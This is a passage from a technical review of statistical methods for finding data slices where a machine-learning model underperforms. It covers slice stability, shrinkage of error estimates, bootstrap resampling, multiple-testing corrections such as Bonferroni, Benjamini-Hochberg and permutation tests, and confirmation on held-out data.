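*V* measures how much coverage varies but not whether the search finds the same slices each time, so it can be low even when the slices are due to chance. In the earlier example of 500 errors scattered at random, the ten worst of 1,000 random slices cover about 20% of the errors. If the errors were scattered afresh, the ten worst would again cover about 20%, give or take a percentage point, so *V* would be close to zero. But the two lists of ten would have an average of only 0.1 slices in common, and on new data each list would cover just under 10% of the errors.

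The same thing happens with real data. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, built sets of nine prediction rules on five different splits of a dataset about galaxies. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the rules explain:

| Method | Average R² on new data | Rules found on all five splits |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.85 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 0.74 | 2 |
| MOSS | 0.83 | 4 |

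RuleFit predicted best, but none of its rules appeared every time. Although these rules predict an outcome rather than a model's errors, the same problem applies to rules that predict errors. Many different sets of rules can perform about equally well, and a small change in the data is enough to change which set is chosen.

#### Comparing lists of rules

The most common way to compare two lists of rules is the Dice-Sørensen index:

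Dice = 2 × rules in both lists / (rules in the first + rules in the second)

Two lists of ten slices with four in common score 8/20 = 0.4. Liu and Mazumder average the index over all pairs of lists. *S-SIRUS* (2024) describes a rule finder for spatial data that uses the same average to decide how many decision trees to grow. By default, the rule finder adds trees until two runs would share about 95% of their rules.

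These studies usually get their lists from ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a different tenth of the data each time. *SIRUS* (2019) also measured rule stability this way. Any two of the training sets share 89% of their rows, so some of the agreement between lists comes from the shared data. Two of the build sets in the four-dataset experiment would share only about 15% of their rows, which makes them a much harder test of stability.

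The index also counts "age over 60" and "age over 61" as different rules. A search that sets its own cutoffs, as FreaAI does, would rarely return the same rule twice, so it could score near zero even if it found the same weakness each time.

#### Comparing members

Comparing the rows that two rules select avoids this problem. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which is the number of rows that both rules select divided by the number that at least one selects. If 200 people in a dataset are over 60 and 188 of them are over 61, the index is 188/200 = 0.94. Both rules must run on the same rows, but the rows don't need labels, so any recent batch of data will do.

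The Jaccard index also works for whole attention sets. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the data have an expected index of only 0.05, so the random strategy that looks good on *V* does badly on this measure. An index of 0.05 is also a useful baseline for other strategies.

*Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) uses the Jaccard index and normalized Hamming similarity, which is the share of all rows that two rules either both select or both leave out. Hamming similarity is misleading for small slices, because two slices that each hold 5% of the data and share no rows still agree on 90% of the data.

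#### Counting how often a slice returns

A single index for the whole list of slices can hide a few reliable ones among many unreliable ones. *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (2020) describes a search for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. The researchers ran the search 60 times over 12 random splits. The full set of groups wasn't stable, but some groups, or smaller parts of them, reappeared repeatedly. The researchers scored each group by how often it reappeared, giving partial credit in proportion to size when only part of it did.

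A slice also recurs more often when only part of its rule has to match. In simulations with 1,000 patients, Neher and Wolfson distorted a model's predictions in a way that depended on two features and their combination. With the largest distortion, their tree found at least one of the features in 92% of runs, but the combination in only 29%. In such a case, a developer might reasonably conclude that a feature such as age matters without being sure of the exact slice.

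The order of the slices can change too. In another simulation, Yang and colleagues compared a small, unusual group with an ordinary group about twice as large, ranking them by support multiplied by KL divergence. With 30 examples from the small group, the ordinary group still came first in more than 20% of the draws. In those draws, a search that reports only its top slice would have returned a false finding.

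#### When changing rules matter

Slices can be real even if the search finds different rules on different draws of the build set. Suppose a model has six separate, equally weak slices, each with 5% of the rows and 12% of the errors, and the budget is 10% of the rows. The search can keep only two, and which two look worst depends on chance. Two draws of the build set would give the same pair one time in 15, and pairs with no slice in common 40% of the time. Yet any pair would cover about 24% of the errors on new data, compared with 10% for random rows.

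This instability does little harm to a bank that only wants to send risky applications to its staff, because every pair of slices contains about the same number of errors. It matters more to a developer who plans to collect training data for the two worst slices, because a different build set would probably have led to a different choice, and four equally weak slices would remain. The rules also change when errors are randomly scattered, but evaluation coverage distinguishes the two cases because it holds up only when the slices are really weak.

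## Restricting the search and shrinking the estimates

A search tends to overstate how badly the model does on the slices it finds, and a developer can reduce this bias before testing any of them. Limiting the search rules out the slices most likely to look weak by chance. Shrinkage lowers the reported error rates, and repeating the search on resampled data shows which slices depend on a few rows.

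### Limits on the search

A minimum support reduces the noise in each slice's error rate. Yang and colleagues redrew the data 300 times for every group that five search methods had found. The estimates of how unusual a group was varied much more for groups with fewer than 50 training rows. Using held-out data removed the upward bias, but the estimates varied about as much as on the training data, and sometimes more. A minimum support is therefore useful even when an evaluation set is available.

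Fifty rows may still be too few for some measures. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared the AUC of two models that predict deaths in intensive care, across 158 patient groups chosen in advance. Groups defined by two traits needed at least 50 training rows, but only 31% of them had enough test patients for a reliable comparison. None of the groups defined by three traits had enough. Even the group of 581 heart patients aged 80 or over was too small. In simulations with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the procedure still reported a difference 61% of the time.

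A minimum support can exclude people who share several uncommon traits. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. A minimum of 25 patients would remove nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity. Analysts often merge such groups into "other", but the model could still be wrong about all six women without any reported slice showing it.

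Limiting the number of conditions per slice reduces the number of candidates and keeps slices large. For example, a build set of 7,330 rows and 14 features, each with ten equally common values, has 140 one-condition slices of about 733 rows each and 9,100 two-condition slices of about 73 rows each. If the true error rate were 10% everywhere and the slices were independent, the measured error rate would be about 3 points too high in the worst one-condition slice and about 13 points too high in the worst two-condition slice. Most of that increase comes from the smaller slice size, which more than triples the noise in each slice. The extra candidates only move the worst slice from 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations above its true rate.

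A short rule can't describe a weakness that appears only when several conditions hold. In the heart-attack data that Neher and Wolfson analysed, most of the groups their method found involved three or more features. A search limited to two conditions could at best return a broader group, with a diluted error rate.

Coarse bins for numeric features stop a search from fitting a slice's limits to individual errors. An age feature with 50 distinct values has 1,275 possible ranges, but only five if each slice must be a single ten-year bin. This works only if the analyst sets the bins without looking at the errors. Bins can also hide a real weakness by splitting it. If the error rate is 30% for people aged 38 to 42 and 10% for everyone else, and ages are evenly spread, the bins for 30 to 39 and 40 to 49 have error rates of only 14% and 16%.

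Pruning a decision tree means stopping or undoing splits that have too little evidence behind them. Fewer chance patterns then become slices, but it is easier to miss a weakness that appears only when two features combine, like the one in young men and older women. Some kinds of pruning don't reduce optimism. Chen and colleagues remove slices on which the model does better than on the broader slice containing them, which shortens the list but keeps slices that look worse than the broader one by chance.

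### A pruned tree on heart-attack data

Neher and Wolfson's tree searches for patients whose risk a model predicts badly. To test a feature such as age, it sorts the patients by age and, at each age, compares the cumulative share of all deaths with the cumulative share of all predicted risk. If patients under 60 account for 20% of the deaths but 30% of the predicted risk, the gap at 60 is 10 points. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age.

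The software then shuffles the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to estimate how large a gap chance produces. It splits on the feature with the strongest evidence, at the point where the gap is largest, and stops if no feature passes a threshold adjusted for the number of features. Choosing the feature before the cut point avoids a bias in ordinary trees, which choose both together and so favour features with many possible cut points.

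Because the totals are shares, the tree does not detect errors that affect everyone equally. For example, a model that underestimates every patient's risk by 10% produces no gap.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and accurate predictions, the tree made a split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. But limiting false splits also makes the tree miss more real problems. When Neher and Wolfson distorted the predictions for some groups by a small, moderate or large amount, the tree made a split in 11%, 36% and 94% of runs, respectively. With 1,000 patients, a tree with no splits is therefore weak evidence that the model has no underperforming groups.

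The real data came from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs that recorded deaths within 30 days. Each patient had received one of two drugs. To avoid mistaking a difference between the drugs for an error in the model, Neher and Wolfson compared each prediction with an estimate of the patient's risk under one drug, streptokinase. They grew each tree on about 18,300 patients, to a depth of at most five splits.

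The six risk models had similar overall AUCs, about 0.78 to 0.82, but the trees found groups whose risk each model misjudged. One logistic regression underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain had taken more than an hour to ease. It overestimated the risk of 5,993 US patients with less severe signs of heart failure and no damage in certain parts of the heart. The two simplest models, which used only age and a grade of heart failure, tended to make the largest errors.

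Neher and Wolfson then re-estimated the error in each final group, or node, on about 6,100 other patients. The weighted correlation between the two sets of estimates stayed high as they dropped more of the small nodes. Dropping nodes with fewer than 50 patients gave a good balance between agreement and the number of nodes kept, and helped most when they built the trees to find miscalibration.

This is good evidence for the large nodes. The two groups above contain about 60% of the patients used to grow the tree, and if the weights reflect node size, groups like these largely determine the correlation. The evidence is much weaker for nodes near the cutoff, since a node of 50 patients would have only about 17 in the checking data. Neher and Wolfson chose the minimum of 50 after seeing the results on that data, so another dataset may need a different minimum.

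### Pulling error rates towards the average

A minimum support treats a slice of 49 rows as worthless and one of 50 as fully reliable. Shrinkage is more gradual. It keeps every slice but pulls its error rate towards the overall rate, more strongly when support is small:

shrunk rate = (errors + *m* × overall rate) / (support + *m*)

This formula comes from the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the slices' true error rates follow a beta distribution centred on the overall rate. A beta distribution is a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Here it is the prior, and *m* is its strength, measured in rows.

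Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, the prior is worth 50 rows, and a slice has 12 errors in 50 rows. The prior acts like 50 extra rows with 5 errors, so the shrunk rate is 17/100, or 17%, instead of 24%. Under the model, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 10% and 25%. The same observed rate shrinks less in a larger slice:

| Support | Errors | Observed rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|
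| 25 | 6 | 24% | 14.7% |
| 50 | 12 | 24% | 17.0% |
| 200 | 48 | 24% | 21.2% |
| 500 | 120 | 24% | 22.7% |

Shrinkage can also change the ranking. A slice with 40 errors in 200 rows has an observed error rate of 20%, which is lower than the 24% for the slice with 12 errors in 50 rows, but its shrunk rate of 18% is higher than that slice's shrunk rate.

#### Estimating the prior's strength

The strength of the prior depends on how much the true error rates differ between slices, which can be estimated from the data. The variance of the observed rates is the variance of the true rates plus the variance from noise. Suppose many slices of 50 rows have a mean error rate of 10%, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, a variance of 36. Noise alone would give a standard deviation of 4.2 points, a variance of 18. The remaining 18 is the variance of the true rates, and a beta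 prior with that variance and a mean of 10% carries as much weight as about 50 rows of data.

If the observed rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the slices would differ much more, so the prior would count as only about 10 rows. The estimate for the slice with 12 errors would then shrink to 21.7%. If the observed rates varied no more than expected from noise, every slice's estimate would shrink to 10%.

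Herlihy and colleagues tested a version of this method, known as empirical Bayes, on samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, using a much larger set of records as the ground truth. Its estimates were substantially more accurate than those based on each group's own data alone, and the gain was greatest for groups of 25 or fewer.

Their 32 groups were fixed and didn't overlap. With a slice finder, the calculation has to include every slice the search examined, because the few it reports are all extreme and are a poor guide to the usual spread. A tool such as SliceLine, which skips most candidates, may not have the figures for this calculation.

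Overlap causes another problem, because overlapping slices have dependent estimates. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that an earlier empirical Bayes correction assumes independence. If one chance cluster of errors raises the error rates of dozens of overlapping slices, the spread in rates can look like real differences between slices, and the fitted prior then shrinks the estimates too little.

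#### Why the prior has to fit

Shrinkage can remove selection bias completely without explicitly adjusting for the number of slices searched. Among a huge number of slices whose true rates follow the prior, those with 12 errors in 50 rows have an average true rate of 17%. A search may pick one of these slices because it has 12 errors, but 17% is already the average for slices with that many errors. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for online experiments.

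The argument fails if the true rates don't follow the prior. If every slice has a true rate of 10% and the analyst has assumed a prior worth 50 rows, the 17% estimate is still 7 points too high. Shrinkage can also make estimates too low when most slices are ordinary and a few are terrible. With the same prior, a slice with 25 errors in 50 rows shrinks from 50% to 30%, even if the model does fail half the time there. Slices can violate the assumption of a single common distribution, as *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns online experiments often do.

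Mudd and colleagues address the second error by shrinking extreme results less. For the slice with 25 errors, their formula gives about 48% instead of 30%, using a normal approximation and the same prior spread. But it also shrinks results less when they are extreme only by chance. If the data showed no real differences between slices, ordinary empirical Bayes would shrink an observed 24% to 10%, while their formula would give about 20%. Their method did better than the alternatives in tests on Meta's experiments, but a search through thousands of slices produces many more results that are extreme by chance.

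#### Choosing what to shrink towards

Kawano and colleagues measured how much shrinkage improves estimates, using data where the true values were known. The data were the results of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. The researchers repeatedly drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated the model's accuracy on each type from that sample. Estimates based only on each type's own results had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points.

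Shrinking the estimates towards a common average barely helped. Shrinking the estimate for each question type towards a value predicted from earlier models' results on that type reduced the error to 6.7 points. The best method tested also corrected for the difficulty of the questions drawn and used the grouping of types into five benchmarks, which reduced the error to 5.9 points. Nobody chose the question types for their poor results, so this experiment shows how well shrinkage reduces noise, but not how well it corrects for a search.

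For a slice such as "women over 80", it may be better to shrink the estimate toward the rate predicted from sex and age separately than toward the overall rate. Herlihy and colleagues' main method does this with a regression that adds a separate effect for a combination only when the data support it. It tended to be the most accurate method for small groups. But if a model fails only on people who have two particular traits, and few people have both, this shrinkage makes the failure look smaller.

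### Repeating the search on redrawn data

Resampling tests how much a result depends on particular rows. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws rows at random from the build set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The developer runs the whole search on many such sets and keeps the slices found in at least, say, 80% of them, counting two slices as the same if they select mostly the same rows. This removes slices that depend on a few errors. It also shows how much a rule's cutoffs vary from set to set, for example if an age cutoff moves between 57 and 66.

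Recurrence is weaker evidence than new data because every redrawn set comes from the same rows. Suppose a slice has a true error rate of 10% but has 12 errors in 50 rows by chance. Its error rate in the redrawn sets will average 24%. If the search reports any slice of 50 rows with at least 8 errors, it will report this one in more than nine out of ten redraws of 50 rows, but in only about one in eight new samples of 50 rows.

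The bootstrap can also estimate the selection bias. For each redrawn set, the developer finds the slice with the highest error rate and subtracts its rate in the original build set from its rate in the redrawn one. The average difference is the estimated bias, which the developer subtracts from the reported rate. This correction tends to be too small when all the slices are equally good, because the redrawn sets carry over chance differences from the build set as if they were real. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) found a related method slightly less effective than empirical Bayes where both apply, but usable in many cases where empirical Bayes is not.

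No correction works best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several in simulated experiments where a company picks the best-performing option. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when the options really differed a lot. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner on one part of the data and measure it on another. For a developer searching for slices, the right correction likewise depends on the differences the developer is trying to find.

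A whole ranking can also fail to hold on separate data. Adu Bonsu ranked the groups of intensive-care patients on one set of patients and compared the result with a ranking from another set. The two rankings had almost no correlation (0.03). Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because one ranking also factored in how many patients in each group died.

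## Correcting for the number of slices tested

The *p*-value from a significance test is easy to calculate for one slice chosen in advance. A slice finder examines thousands of slices and selects some based on the model's errors, so its *p*-values must be corrected for all the slices it examined, including those it discarded.

### Testing one slice

FreaAI uses the hypergeometric test, which compares a slice with random groups of the same size from the same dataset. If the model is right on *K* of *N* rows, the probability that a random group of *n* rows contains exactly *x* right answers is

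C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The *p*-value is the sum of these probabilities for every *x* up to the number of right answers in the slice.

In one German credit slice, the model gets 14 of 21 answers right (66.7%), compared with 76.7% for the whole dataset. The *p*-value for this difference is 0.193, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A slice of that size would be significant only if the model got 12 or fewer answers right.

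For a slice twice as large with the same accuracy, 28 right answers out of 42, Ackerman and colleagues give a *p*-value of about 0.04. But that is the probability of exactly 28 right answers. Their formula uses the probability of 28 or fewer, which is 0.076 and not significant. For 42 right answers out of 63, the *p*-value would be about 0.028.

Slice Finder uses Welch's *t*-test, which compares the average loss inside and outside the slice:

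*t* = (*L*ᵢₙ − *L*ₒᵤₜ) / √(*V*ᵢₙ/*n*ᵢₙ + *V*ₒᵤₜ/*n*ₒᵤₜ)

*L* and *V* are the same averages and variances as in the effect size, and *n* is the number of rows. This test works with log loss, whereas the hypergeometric test needs every answer to be either right or wrong.

Unlike the effect size, *t* grows with support. Slices A (10 errors in 40 rows) and B (20 errors in 200 rows) from the earlier example have effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.25, but their *t* values are 3.0 and 2.8, and both *p*-values are between 0.002 and 0.003. The evidence of underperformance is about equally strong for both slices, even though the model does much worse on A, which is why Chung and colleagues check both measures.

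### Testing many slices

If the model doesn't underperform on any of the slices, eight tests at the 5% significance level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding, and a thousand tests would produce about 50 false findings. Some corrections limit the chance of any false finding, known as the family-wise error rate. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported.

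All of them need valid *p*-values, meaning that an ordinary slice has at most a 5% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05, at most a 1% chance of one below 0.01, and so on. (The permutation maximum produces its own.)

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false finding | Valid *p*-values |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Valid *p*-values, independent or positively dependent |
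| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Valid *p*-values |
| Permutation maximum | Chance of any false finding | Without weak slices, errors are equally likely on any row |
| Alpha-investing | Roughly, expected false findings ÷ expected findings | *p*-values that stay valid whatever the earlier tests found |

**Bonferroni** divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For the 63,861 candidate slices in the census data, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.0000008. If the model's overall error rate were 10%, a slice of 200 rows would need 44 errors to pass, compared with 28 if it were the only slice tested. Sutariya and Petersen use Holm's version, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never reports fewer slices.

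**Benjamini-Hochberg** sorts the *p*-values and compares the *i*-th smallest with *i* × 0.05/*m*. It finds the last one that passes, then reports that slice and every slice with a smaller *p*-value. Here are the cut-offs for six slices:

| Rank | *p*-value | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
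| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |

The fourth *p*-value is the last one below its cut-off, so Benjamini-Hochberg reports four slices, including the third, whose *p*-value is above its own cut-off. An analyst who made no correction would report five. Bonferroni uses a cut-off of 0.0083 for every slice and reports two.

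The *p*-values of overlapping slices aren't independent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate for such slices in large samples if each answer is either right or wrong and the test compares the error rate with a known threshold, such as 10%. The proof doesn't cover lift, which compares a slice with the rest of the data. This comparison can make *p*-values negatively dependent, because if chance makes men look worse than women, it also makes women look better than men. The method may still work when the proof's assumptions don't hold. On census income data, Cherian and Candès also ran two tests that broke those assumptions, and the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% they had allowed.

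**Benjamini-Yekutieli** works under any dependence between the tests, but divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of slices tested. For six slices the divisor is 2.45, and only one slice passes. For 1,000 slices it is about 7.5. *SubROC* uses this correction after comparing each slice with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance.

**The permutation maximum** measures how extreme the worst slice gets by chance:

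1. Leave the features alone and shuffle the errors among the rows.
2. Compute the lift of every slice and record the largest.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Report the real slices whose lift is higher than the recorded maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles.

Shuffling accounts for overlap between slices, because two slices that share rows in the real data also share them in every shuffle. Bonferroni corrects for 1,000 slices as if they were 1,000 separate tests, even if they overlap so heavily that the chance of a false alarm is closer to that of 55 independent tests.

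Raw lift is a poor measure when slices differ in size. A slice of two rows, both errors, has a lift of nearly 100 points. If there are many tiny slices, almost every shuffle will contain one like it, so no large slice could pass. Dividing each lift by its standard error, or recording the smallest *p*-value instead of the largest lift, mostly solves this.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) distinguishes weak control of the family-wise error rate, which holds only if there are no real differences to find, from strong control, which holds whichever differences are real. Shuffling all the errors directly gives only weak control. For the 158 patient groups in the intensive-care study, Adu Bonsu used the Romano-Wolf method, which aims for strong control, and resampled the patients 2,000 times to preserve the dependence between overlapping groups. In nine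 groups, the two models' AUCs differed by clearly more than a preset minimum.

#### Alpha-investing

The other corrections need the full list of tests, but alpha-investing suits a search that tests slices one at a time and may stop at any point. The search starts with an error allowance of, say, 0.05 and risks part of it on each test. In the standard version, a test at cut-off *a* reduces the allowance by *a*/(1 − *a*) if the result is not significant and raises it by up to 0.05 if it is. With a cut-off of 0.01, the initial allowance lasts for about five non-significant results in a row.

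Slice Finder risks its whole allowance on every slice, on the assumption that most real weaknesses are among the first slices it tests. With a starting allowance of 0.05, the first cut-off is 0.048. If the first slice passes and that adds 0.05 to the allowance, the allowance doubles to 0.10 and the next cut-off is 0.091. Under the standard rule, the first failure uses up the allowance, so the search can't report any more slices.

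The guarantee applies to the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. The original method adds a constant to the denominator because the ratio would otherwise be 1 whenever there were no weak slices.

Chung and colleagues report that, on the census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni but also a higher false discovery rate. In their other experiments, they skipped the significance test and treated every slice that reached the minimum effect size as significant.

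### When the same errors choose the slices

A correction can't fix invalid *p*-values. In the earlier example where the true error rate was 10% at every age, the analyst's range of 40 to 49 has a *p*-value of 0.23. When the search moves the limits to 42 and 50, the *p*-value drops to 0.03. This second value is invalid because the usual formula assumes that someone chose the limits without seeing the errors.

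Discarding slices before the test causes a similar problem. Slice Finder tests only slices that reach the minimum effect size. If the slice is a small part of the data and losses vary about equally inside and outside it, *t* is roughly the effect size times the square root of the number of rows in the slice. A slice with an effect size of 0.4 would then pass a one-sided 5% test if it had at least 19 rows. For most slices, passing the filter therefore almost guarantees passing the test.

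Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% on each of 1,000 slices of 50 rows. The slice with the highest observed error rate typically just reaches an effect size of 0.4, with a Welch *p*-value of about 0.007. If no other slice reaches 0.4, alpha-investing counts only one test and reports the slice. Bonferroni, applied to all 1,000 slices, would require a *p*-value below 0.00005.

Slice Finder's ordering does less harm than its filter because it uses effect size only to break ties between slices with the same number of examples and the same number of conditions.

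Geneticists have the same problem when they discard genes that differ little between two groups of samples and test the rest. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) simulated 1,000 datasets with a target false discovery rate of 5%. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the actual rate rose as this filter removed more genes. Filters that ignored which group each sample came from caused little bias. By the same logic, it is safe to filter slices by minimum support because support doesn't depend on the model's errors, but it isn't safe to filter them by minimum effect size, which is calculated from those errors.

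#### FreaAI's 0.01 cut-off

*FreaAI* uses a significance cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.05 for some of its results. But its candidate slices have already passed an accuracy filter, which in the German credit data keeps only slices with accuracy below 66.8%.

Among random groups of 42 people, 7.6% would pass the filter, and 0.57% would have a *p*-value below 0.01. So 7.5% of the groups that pass the filter would also meet the 0.01 cut-off, even though none of them is really weak. Of the 639 candidates from FreaAI's trees on this dataset, 90 had a *p*-value below 0.01. If all the candidates had been random groups of 42 that passed the filter, about 48 would have met the cut-off. This estimate is rough because the real slices varied in size, and it doesn't include the further bias from fitting each slice's limits to the errors.

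The census results are much stronger. The slice of 141 people defined by working hours and employer has a *p*-value of 0.000000082, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 600,000 tests. The *p*-value for ages 33 to 64 is about 10⁻¹¹³, which even a very large search is unlikely to produce by chance.

Ackerman and colleagues leave corrections for multiple tests to future work and call the *p*-value "an initial sanity check". That use is reasonable, because there is little evidence that the model underperforms on a slice that fails even an uncorrected test.

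### Rerunning the whole search on shuffled errors

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) argues that researchers can search for patient subgroups as flexibly as they like, provided they correct for the search itself. For a slice finder, the most direct way is to extend the permutation test to the whole search. The developer shuffles the errors, reruns every step, including the fitting of limits and the filters, and records the best score. After 999 shuffles, the *p*-value of the best real slice is

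(1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as high) / 1,000

If the errors are unrelated to the features, the real data is statistically equivalent to a shuffled copy, so the permutation test is valid however complicated the search is. The test doesn't require a count of the slices or cut points the search considered.

The same reruns can show how many false findings to expect in a long list. If FreaAI reported 90 slices on the real data and an average of 60 on shuffled data, most of the 90 could be false.

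The main drawback is computing time, because the developer has to repeat the search for each rerun, though not retrain the model being tested. At 5.6 seconds per search, 999 reruns of SliceLine on the census data would take about an hour and a half on the same 112-core machine. The reruns could be slower, because SliceLine skips more candidates once it has found high-scoring slices, and shuffled data has fewer of these. AutoSlicer's fastest strategy would need about 14,000 CPU hours. Using 99 reruns would take a tenth of the computing time, but would raise the smallest possible *p*-value to 0.01.

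A significant result is evidence only that errors are related to the features in some way, and one large weak group is enough to produce it. If a census model is clearly worse on married people, a developer looking for other weaknesses can shuffle errors separately among married and unmarried people. Each group then keeps its own error rate, so the test checks whether errors are also related to other features.

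### Error margins that hold for every group

Cherian and Candès correct for the search without rerunning it. They fix a family of groups before looking at the errors, then calculate an error margin for each group so that all the margins hold at once with, for example, 95% confidence. A search can then pick any group in the family, by any method, and the margin for that group still applies.

The margins come from the bootstrap. Each redrawn dataset yields one number, the largest gap across all groups between a group's result in the redrawn data and its result in the original. The 95th percentile of these numbers sets the margins. Tiny groups would otherwise dominate the maximum, so their gaps get less weight. For groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, the margin is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the group's size. Below that share, the margin widens much faster. With a 1%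 cutoff, a group with 0.5% of the data has a margin four times as wide as a group with 1%, whereas the 1/√*n* rule would make it 1.4 times as wide.

In one example, Cherian and Candès tested a model that predicts a range for each answer, where the ranges should miss the true answer 10% of the time. They checked all 1,275 intervals between 51 points on a feature that runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges missed the true answer at most 19.8% of the time in any interval of length 1, and at most 17.0% in any of length 2. The same method can give a lower limit on the error rate, which a developer needs to show that a slice is weak.

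The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the margins held in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 rows, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. Small samples also give wide margins. In one simulation, the method could confirm 15% of the groups that met an error target when it had 100 rows, and 74% when it had 1,600.

Cherian and Candès use the less strict false discovery rate to flag weak groups, because they consider wrongly flagging a group less harmful than wrongly assuring people that the model works well for it. They examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using the records of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. The paper gives the number of groups as both 48 and 58. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure,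 with the false discovery rate limited to 10%, flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

### Testing every cut point at once

A tree that tries every possible age limit runs many tests on a single feature. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, replaces these with one "fluctuation test" borrowed from econometrics and the design of exams. Like Neher and Wolfson's tree, it sorts the rows by a feature and looks for the largest gap between two running totals, here the model's errors and what they would be if evenly spread. The statistic is

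*S* = largest gap / (*σ*√*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the individual errors and *n* is the number of rows. A value above 1.358 is significant at 5%.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 people, so *σ* is 0.3. A gap of 13 errors at any age would be significant. If an analyst had chosen one age limit in advance, dividing the youngest 400 from the rest, a gap of 10 errors would have been enough. Allowing for every possible limit therefore raises the threshold by only three errors here.

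FairTree uses Bonferroni to account for the number of features, splits the data at the largest gap, and repeats the process in each part. It has a second version that shuffles the rows 5,000 times instead. Debelak compared both with SliceLine on simulated essay marks, with five two-valued features. In half of the simulations shown here, one feature shifted the model's average error by 0.2 marks, compared with a spread of 0.5. The table gives the share of 1,000 datasets in which each method reported anything:

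| Rows | Real shift | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 94.7% |
| 500 | None | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | None | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17.4% | 13.8% |

SliceLine's false alarms depend on the sample size because its score uses only each slice's share of the rows and of the total loss. At a weight of 0.9, a slice with half the rows scores above zero if it has more than 56% of the loss. That often happens by chance with 100 rows, but rarely with 1,000. At a weight of 0.6, the slice would need 83% of the loss, and SliceLine found nothing in any simulation. Sagadeeva and Boehm designed the score to rank slices, not to test them, so a positive score doesn't show that a slice is statistically significant.

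The fluctuation test outperforms the permutation test partly because of the kind of error Debelak simulated. The fluctuation test uses signed errors, so it can detect marks that are consistently too high or too low. The permutation test and SliceLine use squared errors, and a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from about 0.25 to 0.29 before rounding. When the groups differed in the spread of their errors, the permutation test identified the problem correctly in 93% of datasets and the fluctuation test in 83%. The fluctuation test's advantage may be smaller for an ordinary classifier, because right-or-wrong errors have no sign.

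Debelak also added artificial errors to a census model's predictions for people under 25 and for those working more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected the two problems, and neither flagged a randomly shuffled feature. The fluctuation test took 21.6 milliseconds and the permutation test 26.4 seconds. When Debelak grouped ages into ten-year bins, FairTree put the age limit at 35 instead of 25.

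FairTree's correction applies to one split at a time. If the first splits are real and leave four groups with no real differences left to find, FairTree tests each one at 5%, and the chance of at least one false split is up to about 19%. A developer who wants to limit that chance to 5% for the whole tree would need a stricter cut-off at each split.

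## Confirming slices on data the search has not seen

A developer can avoid most of these corrections by testing slices on the evaluation set. In the earlier example, a search adjusted an age range to 42–50 to fit chance errors in the build set. Errors in the evaluation set didn't influence that range, so the people aged 42–50 in the evaluation set are an ordinary sample of that age group. The usual test for a single slice is therefore valid, however many slices the search examined.

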